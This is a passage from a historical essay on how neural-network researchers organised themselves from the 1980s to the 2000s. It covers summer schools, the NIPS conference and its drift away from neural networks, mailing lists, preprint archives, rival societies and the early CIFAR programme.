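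| Richard Durbin | 1986 | Sanger Centre, genome sequencing | Sanger Institute, human genetic variation |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | 1990 | Lugano, neural networks | Lugano, neural networks |
| Peter Dayan | 1990 | University College London, theoretical neuroscience | University College London, the same |
| Christopher Williams | 1990 | Edinburgh, probabilistic machine learning | Edinburgh, the same |
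| Rainer Goebel | 1990 | Maastricht, brain imaging | Maastricht, brain imaging |
| David Chalmers | 1990 | University of Arizona, philosophy | Australian National University and New York University, philosophy |

These careers are impressive, but they are also the easiest to trace. Whoever wrote the caption called it a "non-exhaustive list" and presumably remembered the people who became well known. A student who took an ordinary programming job in 1992 would be much harder to find, and there may have been many such students.

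Even in this flattering sample, only Plaut and Schmidhuber were still working mainly with neural networks in 2000, though Dayan's work was closely related. Plaut used them to explain how people read and how brain damage disrupts reading. Psychologists judge a model partly by whether it makes the same mistakes as people, so he had less reason to worry about support vector machines. Schmidhuber was one of the few who kept trying to make the networks themselves more capable.

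Some of the others had moved far from neural networks. Durbin had become one of the leaders of genome research. Chalmers wrote a paper in 1990 on using simulated evolution to find learning rules, but by 2000 he was one of the best-known philosophers of consciousness. People like these count as successes if the schools were meant to train good scientists. The schools had far fewer successes, perhaps two or three of these twelve people, if the aim was to keep neural-network research going through a bad decade.

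A few people were enough to keep the work alive. Haigh credits four groups with doing so, including LeCun's and Schmidhuber's.

### Selection or training

In the 1993 grant abstract, the case for another school rested partly on the "extremely important catalytic effect" of the earlier ones. According to the abstract, many of the field's leading young researchers had attended, and the experience had influenced their research. Grant applicants naturally make such claims, and the first is clearly true. But it is hard to tell how much the school contributed to their success, and anyone who evaluates today's AI safety courses faces the same problem.

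Suppose that 30 of the 150 applicants in 1986 would have become leading researchers whether or not they attended, and that the organisers admitted 20 of them. Half of the 40 students would then have become leaders, compared with 10 of the 110 rejected applicants, or about 9 percent, and the school would look very effective even if nobody had learned anything there.

The organisers could clearly spot talent, since some of the people in the photograph had already done important work. David Ackley had developed the Boltzmann machine with Hinton and Sejnowski, David Parker had independently found a form of backpropagation, and LeCun had developed a related method. Hinton had also invited LeCun, so LeCun's later success is very weak evidence of what nine days in Pittsburgh could do for an unknown applicant.

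A better test would compare the last few applicants admitted with the first few rejected. The two groups should have been about equally promising, so a large difference in their later careers would be hard to explain by selection. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the lists of rejected applicants may no longer exist.

The evidence that the schools made people part of the community is stronger. LeCun and Jordan attended as newcomers in 1986 and were on the planned faculty for 1988. Jordan taught again in 1990, as did Durbin. For 1993 the organisers listed 17 people, including themselves, and at least five of them had probably been newcomers at an earlier school. Michael Mozer, Steven Nowlan, David Plaut and Jordan Pollack are in the 1986 photograph, and Andreas Weigend has a paper in the 1990 volume. Selection explains some of this too, because strong students tend to become teachers. But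 they did not have to teach at this school, and their return suggests that they valued it and felt some obligation to the people who had run it.

My best reading of the organisers' claim would therefore be narrower than their own.

 The schools probably did more to decide whom these students knew than whether they succeeded.

### Why there was no school after 1993

Nobody seems to have explained in print why the series ended. The last volume, edited by Mozer, Smolensky and colleagues (1993), still had plenty of good work. It includes an early paper by Rich Caruana on multitask learning, in which one network learns several related tasks at once, so that what it learns for one can help with the others. This later became a standard technique.

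One possible reason is that students needed the school less. In 1986 they had few other places to go. By 1988, as Touretzky and colleagues noted, there were three neural-network conferences in the US and half a dozen workshops in a single year, and the field had its first journal. The organisers' case for the school had also changed by 1993. They argued that students might have access to leaders in one or two areas but could rarely get good training across the whole subject, from neurobiology to hardware. This was a reasonable argument for a summer school, but the need was less urgent than the isolation students had faced in 1986.

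The schools may also have ended for lack of money. The organisers had to find a new group of sponsors each time, and the boom in neural networks was ending just as they would have been looking for sponsors for a fifth school. The work also fell on a few people, and the gap between schools grew from two years to three before the last one. Touretzky helped to organise all four and may have tired of it.

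A lack of interested students seems a less likely explanation. Kim Plunkett, who had handled much of the logistics in San Diego, was soon teaching a two-week course in England with the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls. The University of Oxford's advertisement, *Summer School on Connectionist Modelling* (1993), invited researchers who wanted to use neural networks in their teaching or research, with no prior knowledge required. The course was still running in 2003, when it cost £950 including accommodation. The university's notice for it, *Oxford Connectionist Summer School*, said that far more graduate students applied for bursaries than could get one.

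Plunkett's course had a more secure income because its students paid for it, and it survived the years when neural networks were out of favour. But it taught psychologists and biologists to use existing methods, whereas the American schools had brought together people who wanted to invent new ones. No similar gathering replaced the American schools in the late 1990s, and students had to wait until the CIFAR programme set up a summer school in Toronto on the same model.

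## NIPS, the open conference that drifted away from neural networks

The summer schools stopped after 1993, but NIPS has met every year since 1987, and the 2026 conference will be the fortieth. Unlike Snowbird, it was open to anyone, and it grew into the leading conference in machine learning. But from the mid-1990s until about 2007, it was hard to publish work on neural networks there, even though the conference was named after them. Many of the neuroscientists who had helped start it also came to feel out of place.

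### Denver, November 1987

Yaser Abu-Mostafa, who had organised Caltech's workshop on Hopfield's model, founded NIPS with Ed Posner, a Caltech professor and chief technologist of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Posner was well connected in the information theory group of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which agreed to sponsor the conference. In his account for Caltech, Abu-Mostafa says they put "Information Processing" in the title rather than "Computation" because of this sponsorship. They had planned to hold the conference in Boulder, Colorado, but moved it to Denver at the last minute.

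Abu-Mostafa ran the programme and worried a great deal about its quality. Neural networks were fashionable in 1987, so an open conference was bound to attract some weak papers, and a physicist or biologist who sat through several might not have come back. Abu-Mostafa wanted to reject a paper by one of his fellow organisers, but Posner told him "you can't go through life like this" and accepted it. It was the only time he was overruled.

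The organisers also recruited from other fields. James Bower, a neurobiologist, was the liaison to the Society for Neuroscience, and Jackel was the liaison to the American Physical Society. The first two speakers were the chip designer Carver Mead, on the engineering side of neural networks, and Terry Sejnowski, on the biological side. About 600 people came.

In 1987, NIPS still covered a wide range of subjects that few other conferences would have accepted together. dblp, an online index of computer science publications, lists 90 papers under *NIPS 1987*. Sejnowski and Gerald Tesauro described a network that learned to play backgammon, and Hinton and McClelland proposed a new learning method called recirculation. Other papers were about programmable chips, optical computers, the smell centres of the brain, and how a catfish tracks its prey.

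### The format and the foundation

NIPS had a single track of talks, so chip designers and neurobiologists sat in the same room. There was time for talks on only a small share of the papers. The rest were presented as posters, large printed sheets that researchers stood beside and explained to whoever stopped. Abu-Mostafa insisted on treating posters as equal to talks, though many conferences rank them lower, and he presented his own paper as a poster to show he was serious.

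Posters are also better than talks for meeting people. After a talk, there may be time for three questions, usually from people confident enough to speak in front of a full room. At a poster, a student can talk for half an hour with one of the few other people who care about the same problem.

After the main meeting, participants could attend workshops at a ski resort, smaller sessions on a single topic. The workshops kept some of Snowbird's informality within an open conference. The founders of COSYNE, the open neuroscience conference, copied both the single-track meeting in a city and the workshops at a ski resort, even though they had left NIPS partly out of disappointment with it.

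The yearly NIPS proceedings mattered for people's careers because departments could count papers that had passed the conference's strict selection. Snowbird was good for hearing about unfinished work, but a young researcher could not show a hiring committee the conversations they had there.

Posner also set up a foundation, which still runs the conference. The summer school had to find new sponsors each time, and Snowbird depended heavily on Jackel and his employer. A foundation can keep a surplus from a good year, sign hotel contracts that an individual would otherwise have to sign, and hand the work to new people. Posner and Abu-Mostafa gave up the organising after the first conference and asked Sejnowski to run the second. NIPS continued after Posner died in 1993, just as the boom in neural networks was ending.

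### Signs of the drift

The best-known evidence that NIPS had turned away from neural networks comes from a paper at another conference. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt (2003) reported in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* that in 2000 the NIPS organisers had pointed out a negative correlation between acceptance and the words "neural networks" in a paper's title. Simard had worked with LeCun at Bell Labs and Platt had published at the first NIPS, so both knew the community well. But the paper only relays what the organisers said and gives no figures, so it doesn't show how strong the correlation was.

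NIPS did not ban neural-network papers. In the same year it accepted *Overfitting In Neural Nets* (Caruana, Lawrence and Giles, 2000), about networks that learn accidental details of their training examples and then do badly on new ones. Giles had also published at the first NIPS, and Caruana had a paper in the last summer school volume.

The correlation also does not prove that reviewers were unfair. LeCun told Mitchell that when perceptrons went out of favour in the late 1960s, people carried on with the same research but called it "adaptive filters" or "statistical pattern recognition". Experienced authors may have renamed their work in a similar way around 2000. If so, many of the papers that still had "neural networks" in the title would have come from people who did not know the conference well, and would probably have done worse even with fair reviewers. Some of the work was also poor.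 In the early 1990s, many articles proposing a new way to train networks tested it only on toy problems or did not compare it with any older method.

A yearly count of neural-network papers would be better evidence, but nobody seems to have published one. Counting by title would not work well, because only about a third of the 1987 titles contain "neural network" or "neural net", although nearly all the papers were about real or artificial networks.

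The most frequent authors at NIPS give a rough idea of what had replaced neural networks there. The *NIPS 2000 Venue Overview* from Paper Copilot, a website that tracks conference papers, counts 152 accepted papers. Ralf Herbrich and Thore Graepel, who worked on learning theory and on methods related to support vector machines, had four each. Vladimir Vapnik, one of the inventors of support vector machines, had three. The *NIPS 2003 Venue Overview* lists Michael Jordan first, with eight papers. Jason Weston, Bernhard Schölkopf and Olivier Bousquet, who worked on support vector machines and similar methods, had four or five each.

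Jordan had been at the first summer school, and Vapnik's co-inventor Isabelle Guyon had written about neural networks in the 1987 proceedings. So largely the same people were still meeting at NIPS after the subject had changed. Their friendships from the 1980s had survived, but they were no reason to keep working on neural networks.

### How peer review turned a fashion into a barrier

LeCun recalls that before about 2007, NIPS and similar conferences rejected most of the neural-network papers he and his colleagues submitted. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his account is plausible even if no one meant to exclude the subject.

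Conferences find most of their reviewers among people who have recently published or reviewed there, so when authors move to new methods, the reviewers follow a year or two later. In its 2015 advice to authors, NIPS explained that it used a paper's keywords to choose suitable reviewers. This works well for a popular subject, but if only a handful of reviewers know about neural networks, many neural-network papers will go to someone who doesn't.

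Strict selection makes the problem worse. In 2003 NIPS accepted 198 of 717 submissions, or about 28 percent. Suppose that papers' average scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, which puts the cut-off about 0.6 points above the mean. If reviewers take half a point off a neural-network paper because the approach seems old-fashioned, the paper has to be 1.1 points better than average to get in, and only about 14 percent of papers are that good. This mild prejudice halves the paper's chance of acceptance. At a conference that accepted 70 percent of submissions, the same penalty would reduce the chance only to about 51 percent. The high standards that Abu-Mostafa set in 1987 helped the conference's reputation, but they also meant that a small change in taste could have a large effect on which papers got in.

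After a rejection, some authors send their work elsewhere and others change subject. A doctoral student who needs two or three good publications to get a job has an especially strong reason to switch. As authors leave, fewer people remain to review neural-network papers in the next round.

LeCun's clearest example comes from a different conference, Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR). In 2011 he and his colleagues submitted a paper on a network that labelled every pixel of a photograph with the kind of object it belonged to. He says it matched or beat the best existing methods and was fifty times faster than the closest competitor. All three reviews were extremely negative. One reviewer asked why anyone would have a program learn which image features to look for when a person could build them in by hand. LeCun thinks the reviewers did not believe a method they had never heard of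 could work so well.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which by then had more reviewers who understood the subject, accepted the paper instead. *Interesting Neural Network Papers at ICML 2011* (2011), a blog post on the previous year's meeting, noted four sessions on neural networks and said that authors were again using the "once disreputable" word "neural". CVPR changed after AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012. LeCun jokes that by 2014 CVPR would not take a paper unless it used neural networks. If he is even roughly right, reviewers were quick to follow the fashion, first against neural networks and then for them.

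LeCun says that neural-network papers began to get a fair reading once enough people were interested in the subject for reviewers to know something about it. He dates this to about 2007, the year NIPS refused to host a workshop on deep learning and the organisers held it anyway. His account suggests that a minority subject needs enough sympathetic reviewers more than it needs the goodwill of a whole conference.

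### The case for the new methods

Reviewers also had good reasons to prefer the newcomers. Suppose that each training example is a list of numbers xᵢ with a label yᵢ, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A support vector machine looks for weights w and a constant b that make

½‖w‖² as small as possible, while yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example.

The gap between the two classes is 2/‖w‖ wide, so minimizing ‖w‖ makes the gap as wide as possible. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, this problem has exactly one best answer, and any correct program will find it. Practical versions also allow some errors and curved boundaries. The user must then choose a few settings, but the program still won't get stuck in a poor solution.

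Training a neural network has no such guarantee. The result depends on the random starting weights, the number of layers and units, the step size and much else. Finding settings that worked still took experience, as it had for the students of 1986. LeCun's group had plenty of experience and could usually get good results, but a researcher without experienced colleagues might reasonably have chosen a support vector machine.

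Simard and his colleagues accepted much of this criticism. They wrote that users faced a "confusing plethora" of neural-network methods, and argued that most of the complications were unnecessary, at least for recognising printed and handwritten documents. The most important step was to get as much training data as possible, and they made more of it by distorting the images they already had. The next was to use a convolutional network, the type LeCun had developed, which applies the same small feature detectors all over an image. They listed several refinements that such a network could do without, including "tangent prop", which Simard himself had come up with at Bell Labs.

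The advice was practical and mostly turned out to be right, but it appeared at a conference on document analysis, where few of the people who had given up on neural networks would have seen it. If the connectionists had written equally plain advice in 1995, more of their colleagues might have stayed in the field.

NIPS grew as it moved away from neural networks. It had 90 papers in 1987 and 94 in 1988, according to Paper Copilot, and about twice as many by 2003, although attendance at AI conferences as a whole was falling for much of that time. If NIPS had reserved its places for neural networks, it would probably have shrunk and lost the best young researchers. Because it followed their interests instead, it still had a large and able audience in 2012, when Hinton and his students presented AlexNet there. The conference was by then much stronger than neural-network researchers could have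 made it by themselves.

But they had to survive until then with little help from NIPS, which did not try to protect unpopular approaches in the late 1990s. Researchers cannot rely on a conference to do that if it follows the best current work.

### The neuroscientists who left

For a time, NIPS was one of the few meetings where computational neuroscientists felt welcome. Experimental neuroscientists were sceptical of theory, and a COSYNE founder, writing in The Transmitter, remembers repeatedly having to defend the value of theory.

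By the mid-1990s that welcome had faded. The founder of the Neural Information and Coding meeting was then a postdoc in the laboratory of Chuck Stevens, an experimentalist who was friendly to theory. The meeting began in Jackson Hole and moved to a different ski resort or mountain village each year, including Snowbird and Les Houches in France. Alexandre Pouget, another of the organisers, later became central to COSYNE, which was first held in 2004 at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York.

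At first a small group did all the work of running COSYNE, and the weeks before each conference were chaotic. The group gradually set up committees to choose the talks and workshops, and hired a part-time coordinator. The conference now needs little attention from its founders. Its sponsors' money goes mainly to travel grants for students.

The annual CNS meeting on computational neuroscience also grew out of early NIPS. Bower (2024) traces it to the same period in *"Experienced" history of Neural Networks*, a message to a mailing list. He sometimes calls himself the "pet neurobiologist" of the early neural-network movement, which suggests that biologists may have felt like outsiders even in 1987.

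Still, the break with neuroscience was only partial, and the field probably became less central to the conference without leaving the programme. The two most frequent authors at NIPS in 2000 were Peter Dayan and William Bialek, with five papers each, and both worked on how the brain processes information. In 2015 NIPS still described itself as covering both natural and synthetic systems.

The neuroscientists could leave NIPS more easily than the neural-network researchers could. They had jobs in biology and medical departments, where NIPS papers mattered little, and they could recruit from a large neighbouring field. Neural-network researchers in computer science departments around 2000 had few colleagues to found a conference with, and they needed to publish at venues that computer scientists respected. Leaving NIPS would have meant giving up most of the audience they hoped to win back.

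The COSYNE founder thinks the gap between theorists and experimentalists has since narrowed, perhaps partly because of the conference. Experimentalists now show equations in their talks. Artificial neural networks, which had faded from computational neuroscience, are again a major influence on it.

### NeurIPS at its present size

Unlike COSYNE, NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018) has grown large. Fesenmaier reports that more than 16,000 people attended in Vancouver in 2024 and nearly 3,000 more took part online.

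The number of papers has grown even faster than the number of people. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 valid submissions to the main track, of which the organisers accepted 5,290, just under 25 percent. Spending two minutes on each accepted paper would have taken three hours in 1987 and more than a week of nonstop reading in 2025. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*, which draws on research at Carnegie China, puts the number of different authors at 25,677 in 2025, up from 9,617 three years earlier.

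No single venue can easily hold so many people. In 2025 the conference added a second site in Mexico City to its main one in San Diego, according to IntuitionLabs, a company that summarised the event. In December 2026 it will meet in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris. NeurIPS (2026) has divided its 13 invited speakers among the three cities, with six in Sydney, four in Paris and three in Atlanta, whereas in 1987 everyone listened to both Mead and Sejnowski. Each city also has its own emphasis, such as robotics in Atlanta and the mathematical foundations of machine learning in Paris.

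An accepted paper no longer guarantees all its authors a place at the conference. Under the registration rules that NeurIPS (2026) published, only the author who presents the paper is guaranteed a place, and co-authors have to register with the general public. If numbers are similar to those of 2025, only about one author in five will have a guaranteed place. The organisers also decide which city each paper goes to, partly at random when a site is full, so two groups working on the same problem could be sent to different continents. The shortage of places may be less severe than these rules suggest, since NeurIPS later reopened registration for the remaining places in Sydney and Atlanta.

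The conference's size has also made the foundation's decisions political. In March 2026, the conference handbook barred submissions from organisations under US sanctions, according to *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. The foundation is in California and has to obey US law. The China Computer Federation called for a boycott, and another national association stopped funding travel to the conference. NeurIPS apologised, blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and changed the text. A foundation protects a conference from losing a patron or founder, but it also ties the conference to the laws of one country, which matters a good deal when so many authors work in another.

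The workshops are now the closest thing NeurIPS has to the early meetings. They are small enough for people with a common interest to find one another, and AI safety researchers are among those who use them. But getting a workshop accepted is hard. NeurIPS (2026) received 454 valid workshop proposals and accepted 102. At least two reviewers considered each proposal's topic and the quality of its organisers and speakers, and the conference also tried to balance research areas. A new group with no well-known members would have trouble meeting those criteria, much as a student without connections had trouble getting into Snowbird.

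## Mailing lists, preprint archives, journals and societies between the meetings

A connectionist who went to the summer school, Snowbird and NIPS in the same year would have spent about three weeks with colleagues from elsewhere. Researchers kept in touch the rest of the year mostly by email and by reading one another's papers. Email lists and a free archive of unpublished papers cost very little to run. Journals and a scientific society were slower and more expensive, but university departments took them more seriously.

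### The Connectionists list

The Connectionists mailing list, run from Carnegie Mellon, was active by 1988. *Artificial Intelligence FAQ* (Dubey, Crabbe and Kantrowitz, 2003) describes it as a technical discussion list open only to students and faculty "actively involved in connectionist research". This rule allowed an isolated student who had started work on neural networks to join without knowing anyone famous, but it excluded people still deciding whether to take up the subject.

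Members of the Connectionists mailing list received a reminder of the posting rules every two months. In 2001 DeLiang Wang copied the rules to a list for hearing researchers, in *Improving SNR on the list*, because he thought Connectionists had less noise. The Connectionists organisers encouraged members to post abstracts of their latest papers, preferably with a web address for the full text. They limited job adverts and did not want requests for reprints. They also gave examples of the right and wrong way to ask for references, since a member who had done no reading could easily waste everyone's time.

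Someone had to enforce all this. Each email carries a record of the computers that handled it, and messages to Connectionists passed through a machine whose address began with "DST", David Touretzky's initials. Langenbacher (1995) sent *Job opening at JPL*, an advert from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, on a Monday morning in October 1995, and it went out in about an hour. A message from the computer scientist John Koza (1995) arrived on a Thursday morning that November and didn't go out until nearly half past one on Sunday morning. Unless a computer fault caused the delay, somebody was probably clearing the queue at the weekend. In 2010 a moderator was still approving messages one by one and asked on a software forum for a quicker way.

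An exchange from May 1996 shows what members discussed. They were debating why a brain might build networks no larger than a task requires. Long (1996), in *Connectionist Learning*, wrote from the University of Central Florida to suggest a reason based on Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data x is the length of the shortest program that produces it:

K(x) = min { length of p : program p outputs x }.

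Long thought that a minimal network might correspond to a minimal algorithm for the same computation. But no program can calculate K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x, for every x, so a brain could not count on finding the true minimum. A journal referee might have taken months to point out this difficulty. Long's message went out within half an hour, and any member was free to answer it the same afternoon.

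### Neuron Digest and comp.ai.neural-nets

Neuron Digest was open to a much wider audience. Its moderator in the early 1990s, Peter Marvit of the University of Pennsylvania, collected messages and sent them out in batches. According to a directory on the website of CCL, a network for computational chemists, it had 2,400 direct subscribers and perhaps as many as 40,000 readers, because many sites forwarded it. The higher figure was probably a guess. Marvit sent out 30 issues between 19 February and 2 July 1993, or about seven a month.

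The 19 February issue of Neuron Digest (1993) included items on chip design, particle-track detection and the bond market, as well as a request to share a room at a conference in San Francisco. In July, the digest published a notice about travel grants for a computational neuroscience meeting three days after the neurobiologist James Bower wrote it. Readers could download back issues or request them by email, though Marvit warned that emailed requests "may take a while".

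The digest also appeared on comp.ai.neural-nets, a discussion group on Usenet, a worldwide system of public message boards. Anyone with access to Usenet could post there. In December 1989 Matthew Zeidenberg (1989), in *New Book*, announced a forthcoming textbook and shared its whole bibliography in a format that software could read. At 2,394 lines, the post would have been slow to download over a poor connection, but a student at a university with no connectionists could have used it as a guide to the field. Over the next fifteen months, the article numbers on one University of Toronto server rose by about 1,850, or about four posts a day.

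By the mid-1990s there were perhaps too many lists. Dubey and colleagues include one for Britain, one in Spanish and separate ones for users of two neural-network simulators. In September 1996 Bijoy Ghosh (1996) sent one conference notice, *CIRA, 1997*, to fifteen addresses, including Connectionists and Neuron Digest, so someone on several lists could have received it several times.

Wang wanted the hearing list run more like Connectionists, but its owner, Dan Ellis, was reluctant. He thought moderation would change the character of the list and certainly mean more work for the moderator. He usually scanned the daily digest and went back to the archive when a topic interested him.

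### Neuroprose and the sharing of unpublished papers

Members of Price's invisible colleges passed drafts to one another, and the Neuroprose archive at Ohio State University let connectionists share theirs with people they had never met. Jordan Pollack, who appears in the photograph of the 1986 summer school, set it up around 1989. An author copied a paper to the university's computer and announced it on the Connectionists mailing list. Readers could log in without an account, download the file and print it.

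Before Neuroprose, an author with a new technical report had to mail a copy to everyone who asked. The archive saved authors the postage, and readers no longer had to know whom to ask. It eventually held thousands of papers, and a site in Finland kept a full copy. It probably needed little beyond disk space and Pollack's time, though no financial records seem to survive.

The web made Neuroprose less necessary, since authors could put papers on their own pages. But this made papers harder to find for anyone who didn't already know which pages to visit. The preprint server arXiv, which physicists had started in 1991, was not yet a substitute. Its section on *Neural and Evolutionary Computing* has only 46 papers for 2004, and the first of these had appeared at a conference the year before. Many researchers did not use arXiv, so the figure is a poor measure of how much work they were doing.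 It does show that in the second lean period connectionists no longer had one obvious place to look for new papers.

### Grossberg and the second community

Stephen Grossberg, one of the scattered researchers Rumelhart remembered from the 1970s, spent the 1980s building a separate set of institutions. Grossberg (2010), *Towards building a neural networks community*, is an editorial he wrote as he retired from editing the journal *Neural Networks*. He recalls there that he began modelling the mind in 1957 as a 17-year-old student, and that journals such as *Psychological Review* sent back his papers without review because they did not publish "that sort of thing". He thinks he might not have survived the pressure against his research if he had not been top of his class when the US was spending heavily on student fellowships.

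Grossberg started with small meetings, as the connectionists at La Jolla had. From 1980 he and Gail Carpenter attached conferences to the meetings of established mathematical and psychological societies, with money from the US Air Force and the National Science Foundation. At a meeting in Scottsdale, Arizona, in 1983, Grossberg lectured every morning for a week to about 50 people, and other researchers spoke in the afternoons. Boston University had given him a research centre with a permanent charter in 1982, and its staff later helped run much larger conferences, which most small groups could not have done alone.

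The first large conference came in June 1987. According to Marks (2010), in *IEEE Computational Intelligence Society Roots*, Robert Hecht-Nielsen, an engineer at the defence company TRW, and Bart Kosko wanted an open meeting on neural networks, the year after the invitation-only one at Snowbird. They persuaded the San Diego branch of IEEE, the engineers' professional body, to sponsor it. IEEE did not allow branches to hold international conferences, so it created a Neural Networks Committee to make the event legitimate.

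Grossberg chaired the conference, which had almost no budget for its programme and publicity. On Christmas Eve 1986, he and Carpenter took thousands of brochures to the post office and spent the afternoon licking stamps because the staff refused to. Almost 2,000 people came, about three times as many as attended the first NIPS the following November.

Grossberg used his lecture there to announce the International Neural Network Society (INNS), with himself as its first president. He wanted the field to have a society whose members elected its leaders. It gained 3,071 members from 38 countries in 14 months. Of these, 27 percent were engineers, 20 percent life scientists, and 19 percent computer and information scientists. Members also had a journal, *Neural Networks*, which Grossberg founded in 1987 so that modellers would not depend on editors like those who had rejected him.

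### Why there were two communities

A dispute over credit was part of the reason. Grossberg's "additive model" describes how the activity uᵢ of each unit changes over time:

duᵢ/dt = −aᵢuᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ f(uⱼ) + Iᵢ.

The first term makes the activity decay, the second adds up signals from other units through the connection weights wᵢⱼ, and Iᵢ is input from outside. Hopfield published an equation of the same form in 1984, and Grossberg complains that people now call it the Hopfield model although he introduced it in 1957–58. Michael Cohen and Grossberg had also published a result in 1983 that resembles Hopfield's proof about energy. Grossberg has a good claim to priority, but Hopfield's version brought in the physicists.

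Bower, who worked with the NIPS organisers, also remembers a rivalry between NIPS and INNS that was full of priority claims. In *"Experienced" history of Neural Networks*, written after Hopfield won a Nobel prize in 2024, he writes that he is glad never to have belonged to the "email from Stephen claiming prescience club". Bower admired Hopfield and was not neutral, but Stephen Grossberg's editorial does contain several such claims.

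The two communities also had different institutions behind them. The researchers at San Diego, Caltech and Bell Labs already had their own small meetings and did not need Grossberg's, while many engineers wanted an open conference for presenting applications. Terry Sejnowski, who ran the second NIPS, founded *Neural Computation* in 1989, so each community soon had a journal edited by one of its own leaders.

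Still, many people belonged to both. David Rumelhart chaired the engineers' 1991 conference in Seattle, and Larry Jackel, from the Snowbird meetings, was one of its programme chairs. Ed Posner, co-founder of NIPS, headed an IEEE committee on neural networks. The organisers may have felt the rivalry more strongly than the attendees did.

### How the engineers fared after the mid-1990s

IEEE and INNS combined their yearly meetings in 1989 as the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks (IJCNN). In January 1991 the IEEE side voted to end the partnership after the 1992 conference in Baltimore because of violations of the written agreement, though the partners later settled their differences. Attendance held up during the dispute, with about 1,100 people in Baltimore and about 1,500 in Nagoya, Japan, in 1993.

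The joint conference was also much easier to get into than NIPS. In Singapore in 1991, the organisers accepted 448 of 543 papers, or 83 percent. If reviewers there had taken half a point off neural-network papers, as in the earlier NIPS example, the acceptance rate would have fallen only to about 67 percent. A conference that accepts such a large share of papers can protect an unpopular subject, but a hiring committee learns little from an acceptance there.

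The journals had more prestige. Marks reproduces a 1994 ranking of AI journals by impact factor, a measure of how often other articles cite a journal's recent papers. *Neural Computation* came first, the IEEE's neural-network journal third and *Neural Networks* fourth, all ahead of *Artificial Intelligence*, the main journal of symbolic AI. The ranking came just before neural networks went out of favour in machine learning. A young field whose papers cite each other heavily can rank high on this measure without persuading anyone outside it.

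IEEE's neural-network council also widened its scope. In 1991 it took in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, and evolutionary computing, in which programs improve by variation and selection. Both fields had critics. In 1993 a writer in IEEE's control engineering magazine dismissed claims for fuzzy logic and neural networks as "pure unsupported claptrap". The council became a full society and in 2003 renamed itself the Computational Intelligence Society, dropping neural networks from its name. Connectionists gained allies and a larger organisation, but neural networks were now one of its three subjects.

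The engineers' institutions nonetheless survived the second lean period. In 2010 Grossberg called IJCNN the largest meeting devoted to neural networks, and INNS is still running. But Hinton and LeCun regained support in machine learning mostly through NIPS and ICML, which their sceptics attended. INNS's *Society History* now attributes the revival of the 1980s to backpropagation, the method the San Diego group had made famous.

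### What cheap channels could and could not do

Email was better than meetings at reaching isolated people. The first summer school turned away about 110 applicants, whereas Neuron Digest could add a subscriber at almost no cost and didn't need a new sponsor every two years. The comp-neuro list, which like the CNS meeting grew out of the early days of NIPS, was still carrying job adverts in April 2026, when Kenji Doya of the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology used it to recruit. A list could still disappear if the volunteer who ran it lost interest, but someone else could take over with a few hours of work a week.

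They were much less useful for judging unpublished work. Neuroprose had no referees, and an abstract rarely tells a reader whether a method works outside the author's examples. With dozens of new papers to choose from, people would naturally start with names they knew, so a student from an unknown department could distribute a paper as widely as Hinton could and still find few readers.

Email sometimes helped to organise criticism. In November 1996 Stevan Harnad sent *Long-Term Potentiation* (Harnad, 1996) to the Connectionists mailing list and four other addresses to recruit commentators for *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints articles together with responses from other researchers. An editor chose the critics and gave them a reason to read carefully.

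Email also did little to build trust. A researcher might tell a friend on a chair lift that a network had failed for three months, but would be less willing to tell a mailing list that included future reviewers and employers, even though such failures were often what beginners most needed to hear about.

Recruitment worked best when organisers used email and meetings together. In 1993 the Connectionist Models Summer School advertised on comp.ai.neural-nets, where a student with no contacts might see the notice. But the organisers still asked for two letters of recommendation, which applicants could not get through a newsgroup.

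## The CIFAR programme and the unofficial workshop of 2007

By 2004 the people still trying to improve neural networks had no small meeting of their own. The American summer school had stopped, and researchers at Snowbird and NIPS had mostly moved on to other methods. That year the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) agreed to fund a new research network led by Geoffrey Hinton. Like the La Jolla conference of 1979, the network began while neural networks were out of favour, so it is one of the few direct examples of what a small group can start in a slump.

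### How the programme began

Hinton had already become a fellow in CIFAR's first programme in 1987, when he had just moved to Toronto, according to *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024). He later spent a few years in Britain and then returned to Canada. LeCun had left AT&T in 2002 to work on neural networks again, and by 2003 he was a professor at New York University.

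In their proposal, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others said they wanted to find out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways. LeCun described a more partisan aim to Mitchell, saying that the group's "explicit purpose" was to revive machine-learning researchers' interest in neural networks. The group probably had both aims. A proposal about brains and vision suited an interdisciplinary institute, and it gave Hinton a reason to invite neuroscientists, who had no stake in the argument over support vector machines.

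It may also have helped that Mel Silverman, who recommended new programmes to CIFAR, had trained as a physician rather than a computer scientist. Someone who had sat on NIPS committees might have told CIFAR that neural networks had already had their chance. Silverman met about fifteen of the researchers at a hotel in Vancouver and reportedly liked their ambition.

Membership was by invitation. *Meet the Man Google Hired to Make AI a Reality* (2014), a magazine profile of Hinton, lists computer scientists, biologists, electrical engineers, neuroscientists, physicists and psychologists. Early members from outside Canada included LeCun, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Seung and Max Welling. Hinton led the programme for ten years.

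### What the money paid for

*CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams* (Mann, 2019) describes how CIFAR's programmes work. Each group meets twice a year in different places, often alongside a relevant conference. Members present unfinished or unpublished work, and the others criticise it. CIFAR pays for travel and gives each fellow a stipend. This was the general pattern in 2019, and Hinton's group may have worked a little differently in 2004. But LeCun also recalls that the group usually held a workshop around the time of NIPS.

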